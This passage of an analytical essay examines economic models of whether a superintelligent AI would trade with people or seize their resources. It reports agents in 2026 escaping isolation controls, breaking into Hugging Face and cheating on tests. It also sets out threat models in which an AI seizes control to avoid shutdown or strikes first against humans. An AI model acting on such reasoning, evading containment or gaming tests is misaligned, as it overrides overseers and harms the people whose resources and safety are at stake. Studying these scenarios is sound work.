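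An AI that starts with no resources has none to use in taking other people's, so Gans's model requires that it can take the weakest person's resources without using any of its own. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI getting started by persuading people or selling them services. An AI could therefore earn its first resources honestly and then use them to take everything else, which is another reason to be cautious about an AI that behaves well while it still depends on people.

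The ban on alliances matters most when the model is applied to AI instead of people. Gans's AI must be stronger than each person, but it never has to face all of them together. Real property owners rely on police, courts and armies, which are alliances against anyone stronger than a single owner. An AI that could overpower any individual but not an army would own the whole economy in the model, but in reality it might be switched off. The result applies to a superintelligence only if it could defeat everyone who would cooperate against it.

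The model's assumption that force takes no resources to use is less unrealistic than it sounds. Rubinstein remarks in his closing comments that when both sides know who would win, the stronger can persuade the weaker to hand things over without a fight. An AI whose superiority was obvious might therefore use very few resources to take what it wanted. The model does leave out reasons for the strong to hold back, such as that people stop producing when they expect to lose everything. Gans himself concludes that a paperclip AI might refuse to build up power at all, because it could lose control of the more powerful system it would need to do so.

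### Land in the Americas

The most common historical comparison is the European colonisation of the Americas. Yudkowsky uses it to illustrate his point that land can be worth more than its owners' labour. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that Europeans could become richer through peaceful trade, as Ricardo's theory says, but might become even richer by taking the land, and that a conqueror sometimes takes both land and labour.

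Colonists did all of these things. They bought furs and deerskins from Native hunters for generations, and Massachusetts at times accepted wampum, shell beads made by the region's Native peoples, as legal currency. In the Andes, the Spanish needed workers for their silver mines and forced local people to dig. Further north, settlers mostly wanted farmland and had little use for the people who lived on it.

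They also bought a lot of land. The best-known purchase is Manhattan, which Dutch colonists acquired in 1626 for goods worth 60 guilders, according to a letter written that year. The sellers may have thought they were agreeing to share the island. Buying made sense for a small settlement because a war would have been expensive, as the condition C < p suggests.

Someone can pay for resources and still be taking them, if the owners aren't free to refuse. From 1790, American law made purchases of Native land invalid unless the federal government approved them by treaty. This gave sellers some protection against swindlers, but it also left them with essentially one buyer, which keeps prices low. In 1835, a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their nation's government, signed a treaty that gave up the nation's land in the south-east for $5 million. Most Cherokee rejected the treaty,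 but in 1838 the army forced them to leave, and thousands died.

The history supports the comparison fairly well. The stronger side paid when paying was convenient, and it could set the terms as its numbers and weapons grew. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* puts it, respect for ownership may not last once relative strengths change. The history is also a reason not to treat past purchases as evidence of security.

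The European colonization of the Americas is only a loose guide to how a superintelligence would act. Europeans weren't better at everything, and early colonists depended on their Native neighbours for food and furs. Disease killed far more Native people than colonists' decisions about land and labour did. Some colonists objected to what others were doing, whereas the AI in these arguments gives no weight to the interests of the people who own the resources. The gap in ability between a superintelligence and humanity could also be much wider than the one between Europeans and Native Americans, and we have no historical case of a gap that wide.

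### What AI agents did in 2026

There is some evidence that existing AI systems do not always respect boundaries that stand between them and a goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how the agents coordinated the attack over several days without authorisation.

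This fits the argument from indifference. The agents weren't hostile to Hugging Face, which just had something useful for their task. But OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly. They weren't building up wealth, and nobody had offered to sell them what they took. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do if it could buy the same thing.

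Cotra, one of the investigators, finds the episode more alarming. She writes, as quoted in Mother Jones, that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is judging how close AIs may be to seizing control, and she could be right even if an AI that did so then found some people worth paying.

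## When would a much stronger AI still trade, or take only part?

A superintelligence that nobody can punish may still hold back from taking everything people have, because it also wants what they will make later. This may be so even if force would use fewer of its resources than buying. Thompson's argument applies the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why some autocrats protect what their subjects produce. A bandit who takes everything from a village finds little to take when he returns, so a ruler who lives off the village does better to leave the farmers enough seed and tax every harvest.

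In Thompson's game about the zinc, people can punish the AI, so it buys the zinc whenever they would lose less by punishing it than by giving up the zinc. He then considers three weaker positions, in which people can flee to a rival AI, live under a single AI they can't leave, or face an AI that has only one chance to take from them. He concludes that people lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, can't leave and face an AI that cares little about the future. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomes the paper as the kind of serious model that people who predict doom from AI have failed to supply, though not as the final word.

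### When people can punish the AI or leave

Punishment deters an AI only if it knows that people would carry it out. In the earlier example, they would spend 40 on enforcement to avoid losing zinc worth 100. If the AI wrongly believes enforcement would cost them 150, it expects no punishment and takes the zinc. People then punish it, and both sides end up worse off than if they had traded.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that mistakes of this kind are especially likely between people and AIs. People struggle to measure what AIs can do or to interpret how they work, and the two sides analyse information differently. He is writing about AIs with broadly human abilities. A superintelligence would probably judge people's intentions better, but people might still misjudge its strength.

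In this case, the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, and equally strong AIs control the neighbouring regions. Each period, the local AI can trade, take everything, or take only part, which Thompson calls skimming. People watch what it does and then decide whether to stay. If it ever takes everything, they permanently move production to a rival's region.

The AI gets S in a period when it takes everything, T when it takes only part, and E when it trades. Once people have left, it gets only s. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E, so the AI never trades and only chooses between taking everything and taking part.

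The answer depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 next period is worth 100δ to the AI today, so a patient AI has a δ close to 1. Skimming for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S now and s in every later period. The AI therefore skims if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

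δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose taking everything gives the AI S = 100 today and s = 5 in every later period, while skimming gives it T = 30 in every period. Taking everything then gives the AI 70 more today but 25 less in every later period. Skimming is at least as good if 95δ ≥ 70, so δ must be at least about 0.74. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 300 to the AI and taking everything is worth 145. At δ = 0.5, the values are 60 and 105.

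Fleeing to a rival AI helps people only if it takes less from them than the local one does. Thompson suggests that the rival might have less use for zinc, be kinder or be better at taking, but neighbouring AIs could agree to treat refugees no better than the local AI does. People also can't take a mine or a field with them. If the local AI could work the mine itself and get 25 a period after they left, instead of 5, it would skim only if δ were at least 0.93.

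### A single ruler

Suppose instead that one AI rules everybody and nobody can leave. If it takes everything, people have less reason to produce, so its income again falls from S to s. Thompson calls taking only a part "taxation", although people get nothing in return. The payoffs are in the same order as before, so the AI taxes people if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. With the same numbers, δ must again be at least 0.74.

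Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. How patient it must be depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, an AI is patient enough if it discounts the future by less than about 36% a year. If the AI is taxing something that takes 25 years to replace, such as skilled workers, the limit is about 1.2% a year.

To take only part, an AI has to be secure as well as patient, because even a long-lived AI might expect to lose its subjects to a rival. If the chance of that is 30% each period, it gives the next period's income only 70% of the weight it otherwise would. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, it then acts as if the factor were 0.69, and takes everything.

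Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that did become powerful would take everything at once.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds that patience can be dangerous too. In this model, an AI earns a reward r at each step, and people have a probability p of switching it off at each step. It can remove that risk by seizing control, at a one-off cost C. With γ as its discount factor, the two choices are worth

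staying under human control: r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

seizing control: γr/(1 − γ) − C

If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, staying under human control is worth about 50 steps' reward and seizing control is worth 99, minus the cost, so the AI gains by seizing control if the cost is below about 49 steps' reward. An AI with a γ of 0.5 would never do it, because staying is worth about two steps' reward and seizing control at most one. Saklakov assumes the attempt always succeeds, which overstates how much the AI would gain by trying.

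The two models are compatible because Thompson's ruler is already in control and Saklakov's AI isn't. A patient AI would have a strong reason to seize control and, once nobody could remove it, to keep people producing. Short-sightedness therefore looks like a sensible safeguard while people can still switch an AI off, but a very bad trait once it has taken over.

Thompson adds that a ruler may gain by limiting its own power. If people make 75 units and the AI takes 40% of them, it gets 30. If a promise never to take more than 35% encourages them to make 100, it gets 35. Some historical rulers made such promises to encourage investment. But the promise only works if people believe it, and nobody can force the AI to keep it. People would still have to rely on the AI wanting their future output, as they did before the promise.

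### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI is too strong to punish and expects only one chance to take from people. It might have only one chance if many AIs were competing for the same zinc and none could be sure of keeping it. The AI then has no reason to hold back so that it can take more later, but it still can't take zinc that nobody has mined.

People move first, and can produce either a lot of zinc or only enough for their own use. If they produce a lot, the AI takes all of it. If they produce only enough for themselves, the AI can take the little they have, ignore them and do something else, or pay now for zinc they will deliver later.

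Here the AI gets S from taking a large output, E from trade, I from ignoring people and s from taking the little that they keep for themselves, with S > E > I > s. Because it pays before it receives the zinc, it values trade at only βE, where β is its discount factor between payment and delivery. It pays in advance if

βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I/E

If trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 40, β must be at least 0.8. If its time has no better use and ignoring them is worth only 10, a β of 0.2 is enough. People foresee this, so they produce only for themselves and wait for an offer. If none comes, they stay poor, but the AI leaves them alone.

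Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's research into banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Travelling traders there were strong enough to rob the villagers who supplied ivory and rubber. The villagers kept little worth stealing and traded on credit, so the traders had to pay first and come back for the goods.

It is less clear that people would deliver what a superintelligence had already paid for. Thompson says they would, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. But he doesn't count the work they would save by breaking their promise. If digging the zinc is more trouble than their few possessions are worth, they do better to keep the payment and lose the possessions, so an AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay them.

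The AI could solve this problem by threatening people with something worse than losing a few possessions. But then it could make the same threat at the start and order them to dig without pay. Withholding output works against a robber who can't force anyone to work, but a superintelligence might well be able to do that.

Competition between AIs also makes it riskier to pay early, since another AI might take the zinc before delivery. With a β of 0.95 and the payoffs of 50 and 40, the AI pays only if the chance of losing the zinc this way is below about 16%.

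People would also have to withhold their output together. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows in a bargaining model that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group receives only what it would have had without a deal. A town that refuses to mine zinc gains nothing if the next town accepts a lower price, however badly the AI needs the metal.

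### What counts as avoiding catastrophe

The table shows what the AI does in each of Thompson's cases. Patience makes no difference when people can punish the AI cheaply.

| People's position | If the AI is patient | If the AI is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish the AI cheaply | It pays the market price | It pays the market price |
| They can flee to a rival AI | It takes part of their output every period | It takes everything once, and they flee to a rival that takes part |
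| They live under one AI and can't leave | It takes part of their output every period | It takes everything, then whatever little they still make |
| The AI has one chance, and they withhold output | It pays in advance | It ignores them, and they live at subsistence |

Thompson says that people's welfare gets worse from each case to the next, but his payoffs don't fit that order. People who face a patient AI with only one chance get the full benefit of trade, just as they would with working courts and police, while the subjects of a patient ruler lose part of their output forever. The results differ because Thompson lets people withhold output in the first case but gives them no choices in the second. If people could make a bandit pay by refusing to work, refusing should also have some effect on a ruler who needs next year's harvest.

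Thompson counts taxation as avoiding catastrophe and applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time. He sees this self-interest as "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", though it would not protect anyone from cruelty that raised output.

Thompson's AI leaves people just enough to keep them producing, which doesn't guarantee them any particular standard of living. If they make 100 units and would work as hard with 40 as with 70, the AI has no reason to leave them 70. It also has no reason to feed anyone who will produce less than they consume, such as most old people and many who are seriously ill, unless letting them die would make others work less. People might reasonably prefer this to extinction, but many would still call it a catastrophe.

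### Replacing people with machines

Thompson's AI, which can't be punished, stops short of taking everything only because human output is worth keeping. He supports this assumption with a footnote about comparative advantage. But an AI that can choose its suppliers will compare people with the machines that could replace them.

Thompson doesn't give his ruler this option, so the arithmetic that follows is not his. Let the AI take everything in the first period and then put machines on the same land, which yield M = 40 in every later period. This is worth S + δM/(1 − δ), and taxing people is better only if

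δ(S − M) ≥ S − T

With S = 100 and T = 30, this becomes 60δ ≥ 70. The discount factor would have to be at least 1.17, but it can't exceed 1, so taxation is the worse choice at every level of patience.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing people | Value of taking everything and leaving people there | Value of taking everything and installing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | 140 |
| 0.74 | 115 | 114 | 214 |
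| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 460 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 4,060 |

A more patient AI will now pay more to replace people with machines. If installing the machines has a cost, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 will pay up to 35 to replace its subjects, since its next best option is to take everything and leave them there. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.99, would otherwise tax its subjects and will pay up to 1,060 to replace them.

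An AI with less productive machines might still tax people. If the machines yielded 20 a period, it would do so if its discount factor were at least 0.875. Once the machines yield as much as the tax, even a very patient AI would no longer tax people. An AI could therefore treat people tolerably for decades, then stop when its machines improved, without any change in its goals.

People might keep their place longer by paying more. If they make 100 and can live on 40, they could pay a tax of 60. The AI would do better with that tax than with machines that yield 40, provided its discount factor is at least 0.67. But people would then live at subsistence and have nothing more to offer when the machines improved again. They would be safer while the AI still had empty land for its machines.

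Mohseni makes a more general version of this argument. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people. An AI that doesn't care about them will give them at most 1 − θ of all resources, because it would do better alone if it gave them more. If people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, they could get that from an AI that would lose half its output without them. They couldn't get it from one that would lose only a tenth. (This assumes that a fifth is also enough to keep them productive.)

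This condition doesn't depend on the AI's overall ability. If the AI became a thousand times as productive both with and without people, it would still give them at most the same share. Competition between AIs doesn't raise this limit either. Rival AIs may bid for people's cooperation until people receive its full value, but that value is still only 1 − θ. Being able to flee to a rival therefore protects people less as AIs come to need them less.

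People who can damage the AI can raise the limit on how much it would give them. Suppose the AI would lose 10% of its potential output without them, and they could destroy a further 15%. It might then give them up to 25% of all resources, which is more than the 20% they need. But their ability to do damage would have to grow with the AI. If its output rose tenfold and they could do only the same damage as before, that damage would fall from 15% of its output to 1.5%.

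Mohseni uses a stricter standard than Thompson, since people who pay a heavy tax have avoided catastrophe but may be much poorer than they were before AI. Better technology could make that standard easier to meet. If people needed only 1% of all resources to live as well as before, an AI that would lose 2% of its output without them could leave them that share and still come out ahead. If it would lose nothing without them, and they couldn't hurt it, it would have no selfish reason to leave them anything.

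Partners in biology can lose their place in this way. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They have lasted for well over a billion years because their hosts need them. But a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the work that had made them necessary. Mohseni assumes that AIs will also stop needing people, but accepts that they might still need them if new tasks for people kept appearing.

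A self-sufficient AI might have little reason to take from people but still harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could then bribe it to stop. But the bribe would have to be something the AI wanted, and a self-sufficient AI might not want anything people had.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humanity sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this is because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give in return, and that it has little to do with how weak they are. Ants could clean pipes, chase away other insects or carry glue into cracks, and nobody can get these services by robbing them.

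She estimates that an ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million would need 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises the daily pay to $5 so that the ants would prefer the job to foraging. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony could move about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants would be much cheaper than a human cleaner, who costs around $35 an hour in America.

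A superintelligence could talk to us, so the obstacle Grace identifies wouldn't apply. She also doubts that a gap in understanding would prevent trade, because a simple bargain needs few shared concepts. But to clean a cafeteria, ants would also have to remember the agreement and keep to it, and Grace allows that they may lack the memory for this. An AI might similarly find people too slow or unreliable to be worth instructing.

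The main objection to her argument is that a machine could do the work with fewer resources. A $300 robot vacuum cleaner that lasts three years costs about 27 cents a day, plus a little electricity. A cafeteria owner who could talk to ants would still buy the robot. Ants would be worth paying only for jobs where we have no good machine, such as work inside a narrow pipe. A superintelligence could presumably build machines for most human jobs.

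Grace partly anticipates this. She expects people to become less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, because ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while.

In her best example, the ants don't need any useful skills. If we could offer them a plate of honey in the garden to leave the house, both sides would gain, because we would avoid the trouble of killing them. People could likewise sell a superintelligence their willingness to move out of its way, but it would pay at most what it would cost to remove them. If an exterminator charges $150, a householder might give the ants a lot of honey, but if a $3 spray works just as well, the ants will get less than $3 worth of honey.

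Communication also doesn't ensure that the stronger side will trade. People can communicate with dogs, and sometimes exchange a treat for good behaviour, but mostly they own dogs and decide which ones will breed. Beekeepers take honey but leave the hive enough food for the winter, or replace the honey with sugar syrup, so that the bees survive to make more. This arrangement is close to how Thompson's patient ruler treats people, and it would last only until something else made honey more cheaply.

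### An AI that can't trust its helpers

Gans gives a reason for restraint that would apply even if people produced nothing an AI wanted. In the jungle economy, an AI takes everything once it is stronger than everybody else, but it has to become that strong first. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in it.

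An AI that wants to make paperclips would need a helper that wants power instead, is stronger than its maker and has a use for its maker's resources. The paperclip AI would be in the same position as people building a superintelligence. It foresees that the helper would take everything and leave it unable to make paperclips, so it never switches the helper on.

The paperclip AI can still build AIs that look for better ways to make paperclips, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. These research AIs won't build a power-seeking AI either, since they would lose control of it too. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would get resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence couldn't make people worse off. (It could still outbid them for land.)

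Gans's proof assumes that the helper hands nothing over. His conclusion is weaker if the AI thinks it might keep control of the helper. Say the AI has 10 units of resources from trade, and a helper could collect 200 units from everybody else. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average would switch the helper on if it thought the chance of receiving all 200 was above 5%, even if it would otherwise lose its own 10. Competition might also push it to take the risk. Human developers who worry about losing control of AI still build more powerful systems, partly because they expect their rivals to.

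If the AI could control its helper completely, it would have no reason to hold back. Gans doubts that it could do this just by giving the helper the goal of collecting resources on its behalf. The helper could never be certain that it had enough power to finish the job, so it would keep accumulating more, and might use resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. But this argument assumes that a superintelligence would be no better than people at designing another AI's goals.

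The AI would need no helper if it could make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals. Gans accepts that it could then take everything, as in the jungle economy, but says his paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible. Thompson assumes that his AI can control any helpers it creates, so his argument doesn't rely on this form of restraint.

If Gans is right, research on controlling AI could inadvertently help a misaligned AI. If it learned people's methods for building AIs that reliably do as their makers intend, it could build the power-seeking helper that had previously been too risky to switch on.

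## Would property law shared with AIs protect human owners?

If there are many AIs, they will probably want to lend, invest and trade among themselves. Suppose one AI pays another to build a power station over five years. Neither will begin unless it knows who owns the half-built station and who will stop a third AI from seizing it, so they need property law or something like it. People who own shares and land might be safe under the same law even if they could not defend their property, because an AI that robbed them would weaken rules it relies on.

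The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). He compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't expect to sell their skills there, so they care mainly that the locals obey the law and respect property. Similarly, he says, people needn't care much what the robots want if the robots get it mostly through voluntary trade. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values*, he adds the condition that the robots must keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. People's "retirement income" should then buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

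Hanson returned to the idea in *Chalmers Reply #2*. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which developers could prove that AIs, and every system those AIs built, would keep certain benign values. Hanson thinks it would be far easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. The forum post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would be far better than one they could merely trade with. This is surely true, but Hanson is arguing that law may be easier to get.

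In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi, who expects people to live entirely off income from what they own, argues that an AI with no legal standing has nothing to lose by revolting, and that wages and savings would give it something to lose. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips, he says, could take a job, invest its pay and buy paperclips. He accepts that some goals would lead an AI to rebel whatever rights it had.

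### How much AIs would lose by robbing people

A simple calculation shows when this reason would be strong enough. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth, and robbing them would frighten investors so much that everything the AIs own lost a fraction d of its value. Ignoring the cost of the robbery itself, the AIs lose by it as a group if

d(1 − h) > h

If people own half of everything, AIs would profit from robbing them unless doing so destroyed all of the AIs' own wealth. If people own 5%, robbery becomes unprofitable if it lowers the value of the AIs' property by about 5.3%, and if they own 0.1%, a fall of about 0.1% is enough. People might therefore become safer as their share of wealth shrank, and Growiec and colleagues expect it to shrink in an economy shared with AIs.

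Nobody knows how large d would be. It depends on whether AIs that saw people lose their property would expect to lose their own next. A single AI could also keep everything it stole while bearing only a small part of the general loss, so the others would have to police it. They would do that only if they considered taking a person's property to be theft.

### What protects retired people

Most retired people do little or no paid work, yet the working population doesn't seize their property. Retired people vote in large numbers, and many have children who would object. Workers also expect to grow old. Retired people's property is hard to separate from everyone else's, since pension funds and banks hold shares in the same companies. If a government began seizing shares from everyone over 65, people of 60 would rush to sell theirs.

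Family affection would not protect people from AIs, and votes would do so only if elected governments could still control the AIs. AIs might have something like the fear of growing old. Models become obsolete quickly, so an AI that expects better ones to overtake it has a reason to want laws that protect whoever is overtaken. But it would not have this reason if it could upgrade itself, or if its successors shared its goals. Of these protections, mixed ownership would apply best to AIs, provided people and AIs hold shares in the same companies.

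Hanson's retired people live abroad, where they have no vote and few relatives, and foreigners and minorities have often been less secure. In 1972, Idi Amin gave most of Uganda's Asian minority 90 days to leave, and his government handed many of their businesses to its supporters. The economy suffered badly, but that prospect hadn't stopped him. A superintelligence would presumably foresee such damage better than Amin did, but it would also better recognise when the damage would be small.

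*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes an older example from a history by Pieter Emmer. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and made its victims surrender everything they owned. Foreign merchants then grew reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The seizures unsettled everybody's trade, much as Assadi would predict. But the Inquisition kept the money while others bore the losses, so it continued the seizures.

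### A game in which both sides strike first

Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI property rights depends on people having something to sell. Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company gains by switching it off or retraining it, and the police will take the company's side. An AI that foresees this has a reason to act first.

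Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to permanently stop the other from pursuing its goals. Humans can attack by shutting AIs down or retraining them. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

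If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to switch them off.

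A legal right not to be switched off would help only in some versions of the game. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, but would have to leave the AIs more than the 1,000 the AIs could get by fighting. Humans would also have to keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Both conditions can be met if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have 3,999. Humans might also withdraw the right when it became expensive.

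A treaty not to attack wouldn't work either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts. For instance, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. The AI would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it or its property. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

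In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs keep trading | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but still does best to attack if it expects an attack, so peace depends on trust. If the AIs expect only 5,001 from trade, they should strike first if they think there is more than a 0.1% chance that humans are about to attack. That threshold rises to 50% if they expect 6,000 and to 96% if they expect 30,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while humans could still make AIs work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would show that humans meant to cooperate.

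Some evidence from human history supports the idea that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both cases involve only people, and neither side was vastly more able than the other.

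### The trade still to come

Peace is harder to secure than the figure of 1,667 suggests. Salib and Goldstein count a successful attack as worth 5,000 in total whenever it happens, as if the attacker gave up everything it had earned from trade. An AI would more likely keep its earnings. In a three-round example in their appendix, each round of trade is worth 4 and a surprise attack is worth 10, so trading throughout brings 12. An AI that traded twice, kept the 8 and then attacked would get 18. Such an AI should compare an attack only with the trade it still expects, however long relations have been good.

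They also assume that future trade is worth as much as present trade, and say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more rounds are needed. But if the future counts for little enough, no number of rounds would make trade better than attacking. Suppose that after each deal there is a 0.1% chance that the AIs will have no further use for people. The AIs can then expect about 1,000 deals, worth 3,000 in total, and would do better to attack. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the chance would have to be below 0.06% per deal, or about 20% a year at one deal a day. The payoffs are invented, so the 20% is not a forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on people staying useful.

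Salib and Goldstein say that AI rights would stop protecting people who had nothing AIs wanted to buy. AIs would then do best to seize those people's resources immediately. People could sell land and minerals, but only until the AIs had bought all they wanted. After that, AI rights would protect people only if their labour was worth paying for.

They think it could be, for the reasons Noah Smith gives. An AI searching for prime numbers, for example, might pay people to maintain its servers if it were short of chips. If it were short of energy instead, it would have a strong incentive to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

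Salib and Goldstein's argument is mainly about AIs that are roughly as capable as humans and could lose a war with them. They allow that a superintelligence might also find people useful or fear losing resources in a fight. But they accept that rights would make no difference if an AI could defeat humanity with almost no risk and gained nothing from trade. Hanson's retired people already have little to sell, so the incentives in Salib and Goldstein's game can't protect them. They would have to rely on AIs wanting to preserve the law for the AIs' own use.

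Even when people and AIs both prefer peace, people may not keep all their property. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% from war and would accept peace only if people kept less than 24%. People who legally owned half of everything would then have to give up more than half of their property to avoid a war.

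### One law for AIs and another for people

AIs could have reliable property law among themselves and exclude humans from it. Courts in the American South enforced contracts between slaveholders while denying enslaved people the right to own property or make contracts. Lenders accepted enslaved people as collateral, so slaveholders' credit partly depended on denying them those rights. In 1857, the Supreme Court ruled in the Dred Scott case that Black Americans, whether enslaved or free, could not be citizens and so could not sue as citizens in federal court. Native owners fared little better once settlers had the power to set the terms.

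These legal orders lasted for generations, and slaveholders kept trusting each other's contracts even though enslaved people had none. When robbers target a group that everyone can recognise, their trading partners learn little about their own safety. So d in the earlier calculation could be close to zero.

A defender of Hanson's view can reply that human and AI property would be harder to separate. If people and AIs held shares in the same companies and owed each other money, seizing human property would mean cancelling debts that AI banks relied on and voiding contracts that AI firms had signed. The AIs would also differ from one another more than slaveholders did, so a rule that allowed the strong to rob the least capable owners might next be used against older AIs.

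This is a reasonable argument for AIs that resemble today's businesses, but it may not apply to superintelligences. They could easily tell people from machines, and they might quickly untangle mixed ownership and compensate only the AI creditors. They might also be able to inspect each other's programs to check that a promise was sincere. In that case, they wouldn't need to judge each other by how they treated people.

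### Changing the law

A reader commenting on *Chalmers Reply #2* objects that property ownership is only a social and political convention that whoever holds power can change. AIs could legally take human property if they could pass a law that gave it to them.

Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite case, in which AIs own property but only humans can vote. They ask whether humans might tax AIs so heavily that the AIs' rights became worthless. They think this needn't happen, because immigrants and foreign companies often own property securely in countries where they can't vote. Few governments tax them that heavily, since it would destroy the benefits of having them there.

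This gives some comfort to human owners in a world governed by AIs, but it depends on the government wanting the owners' business. A country that drives out foreign companies loses their factories and skills, whereas a government of superintelligences that taxed people into poverty would lose little if they supplied nothing it wanted. Constitutions can slow confiscation, for example by requiring compensation, but they too depend on someone willing to enforce them.

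Salib and Goldstein would try to stop AIs from reaching that position. In return for their rights, AIs would have to accept duties such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or the right to make certain contracts. Penalties would have to reflect how much a breach helped the AI escape control, rather than the harm done so far, because the breach might do no harm until the AI was too strong to punish. For emergencies, they suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

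Both the duties and the emergency system would become harder to maintain as AIs grew richer and stronger. Companies might also be unwilling to build AIs that kept their earnings, a question Salib discusses in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

### Losing property legally

People could also lose their land under laws that never changed and that everyone obeyed. Suppose a family owns land worth $200,000 and pays 1% of its value in tax each year. If machines bid up the price of land 100-fold, the family's annual tax rises from $2,000 to $200,000. Unless the family can earn that much from the land or borrow against it, it has to sell. The $20 million it receives would buy a great many manufactured goods, but only the same amount of land, with the same tax bill.

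Rising prices most hurt people whose bonds or pensions pay a fixed amount. If a household spends its $40,000 a year of bond income on food, heating and rent, and those prices rise by 10% a year, the same necessities will cost about $269,000 a year after 20 years. Owners of land or shares in the machine economy would do better, because they would receive part of the rents and profits that made life expensive. Governments could let people postpone land tax until they sold the land or died, and some American states already do this for older homeowners. Many states also stop creditors from taking the whole value of a debtor's home.

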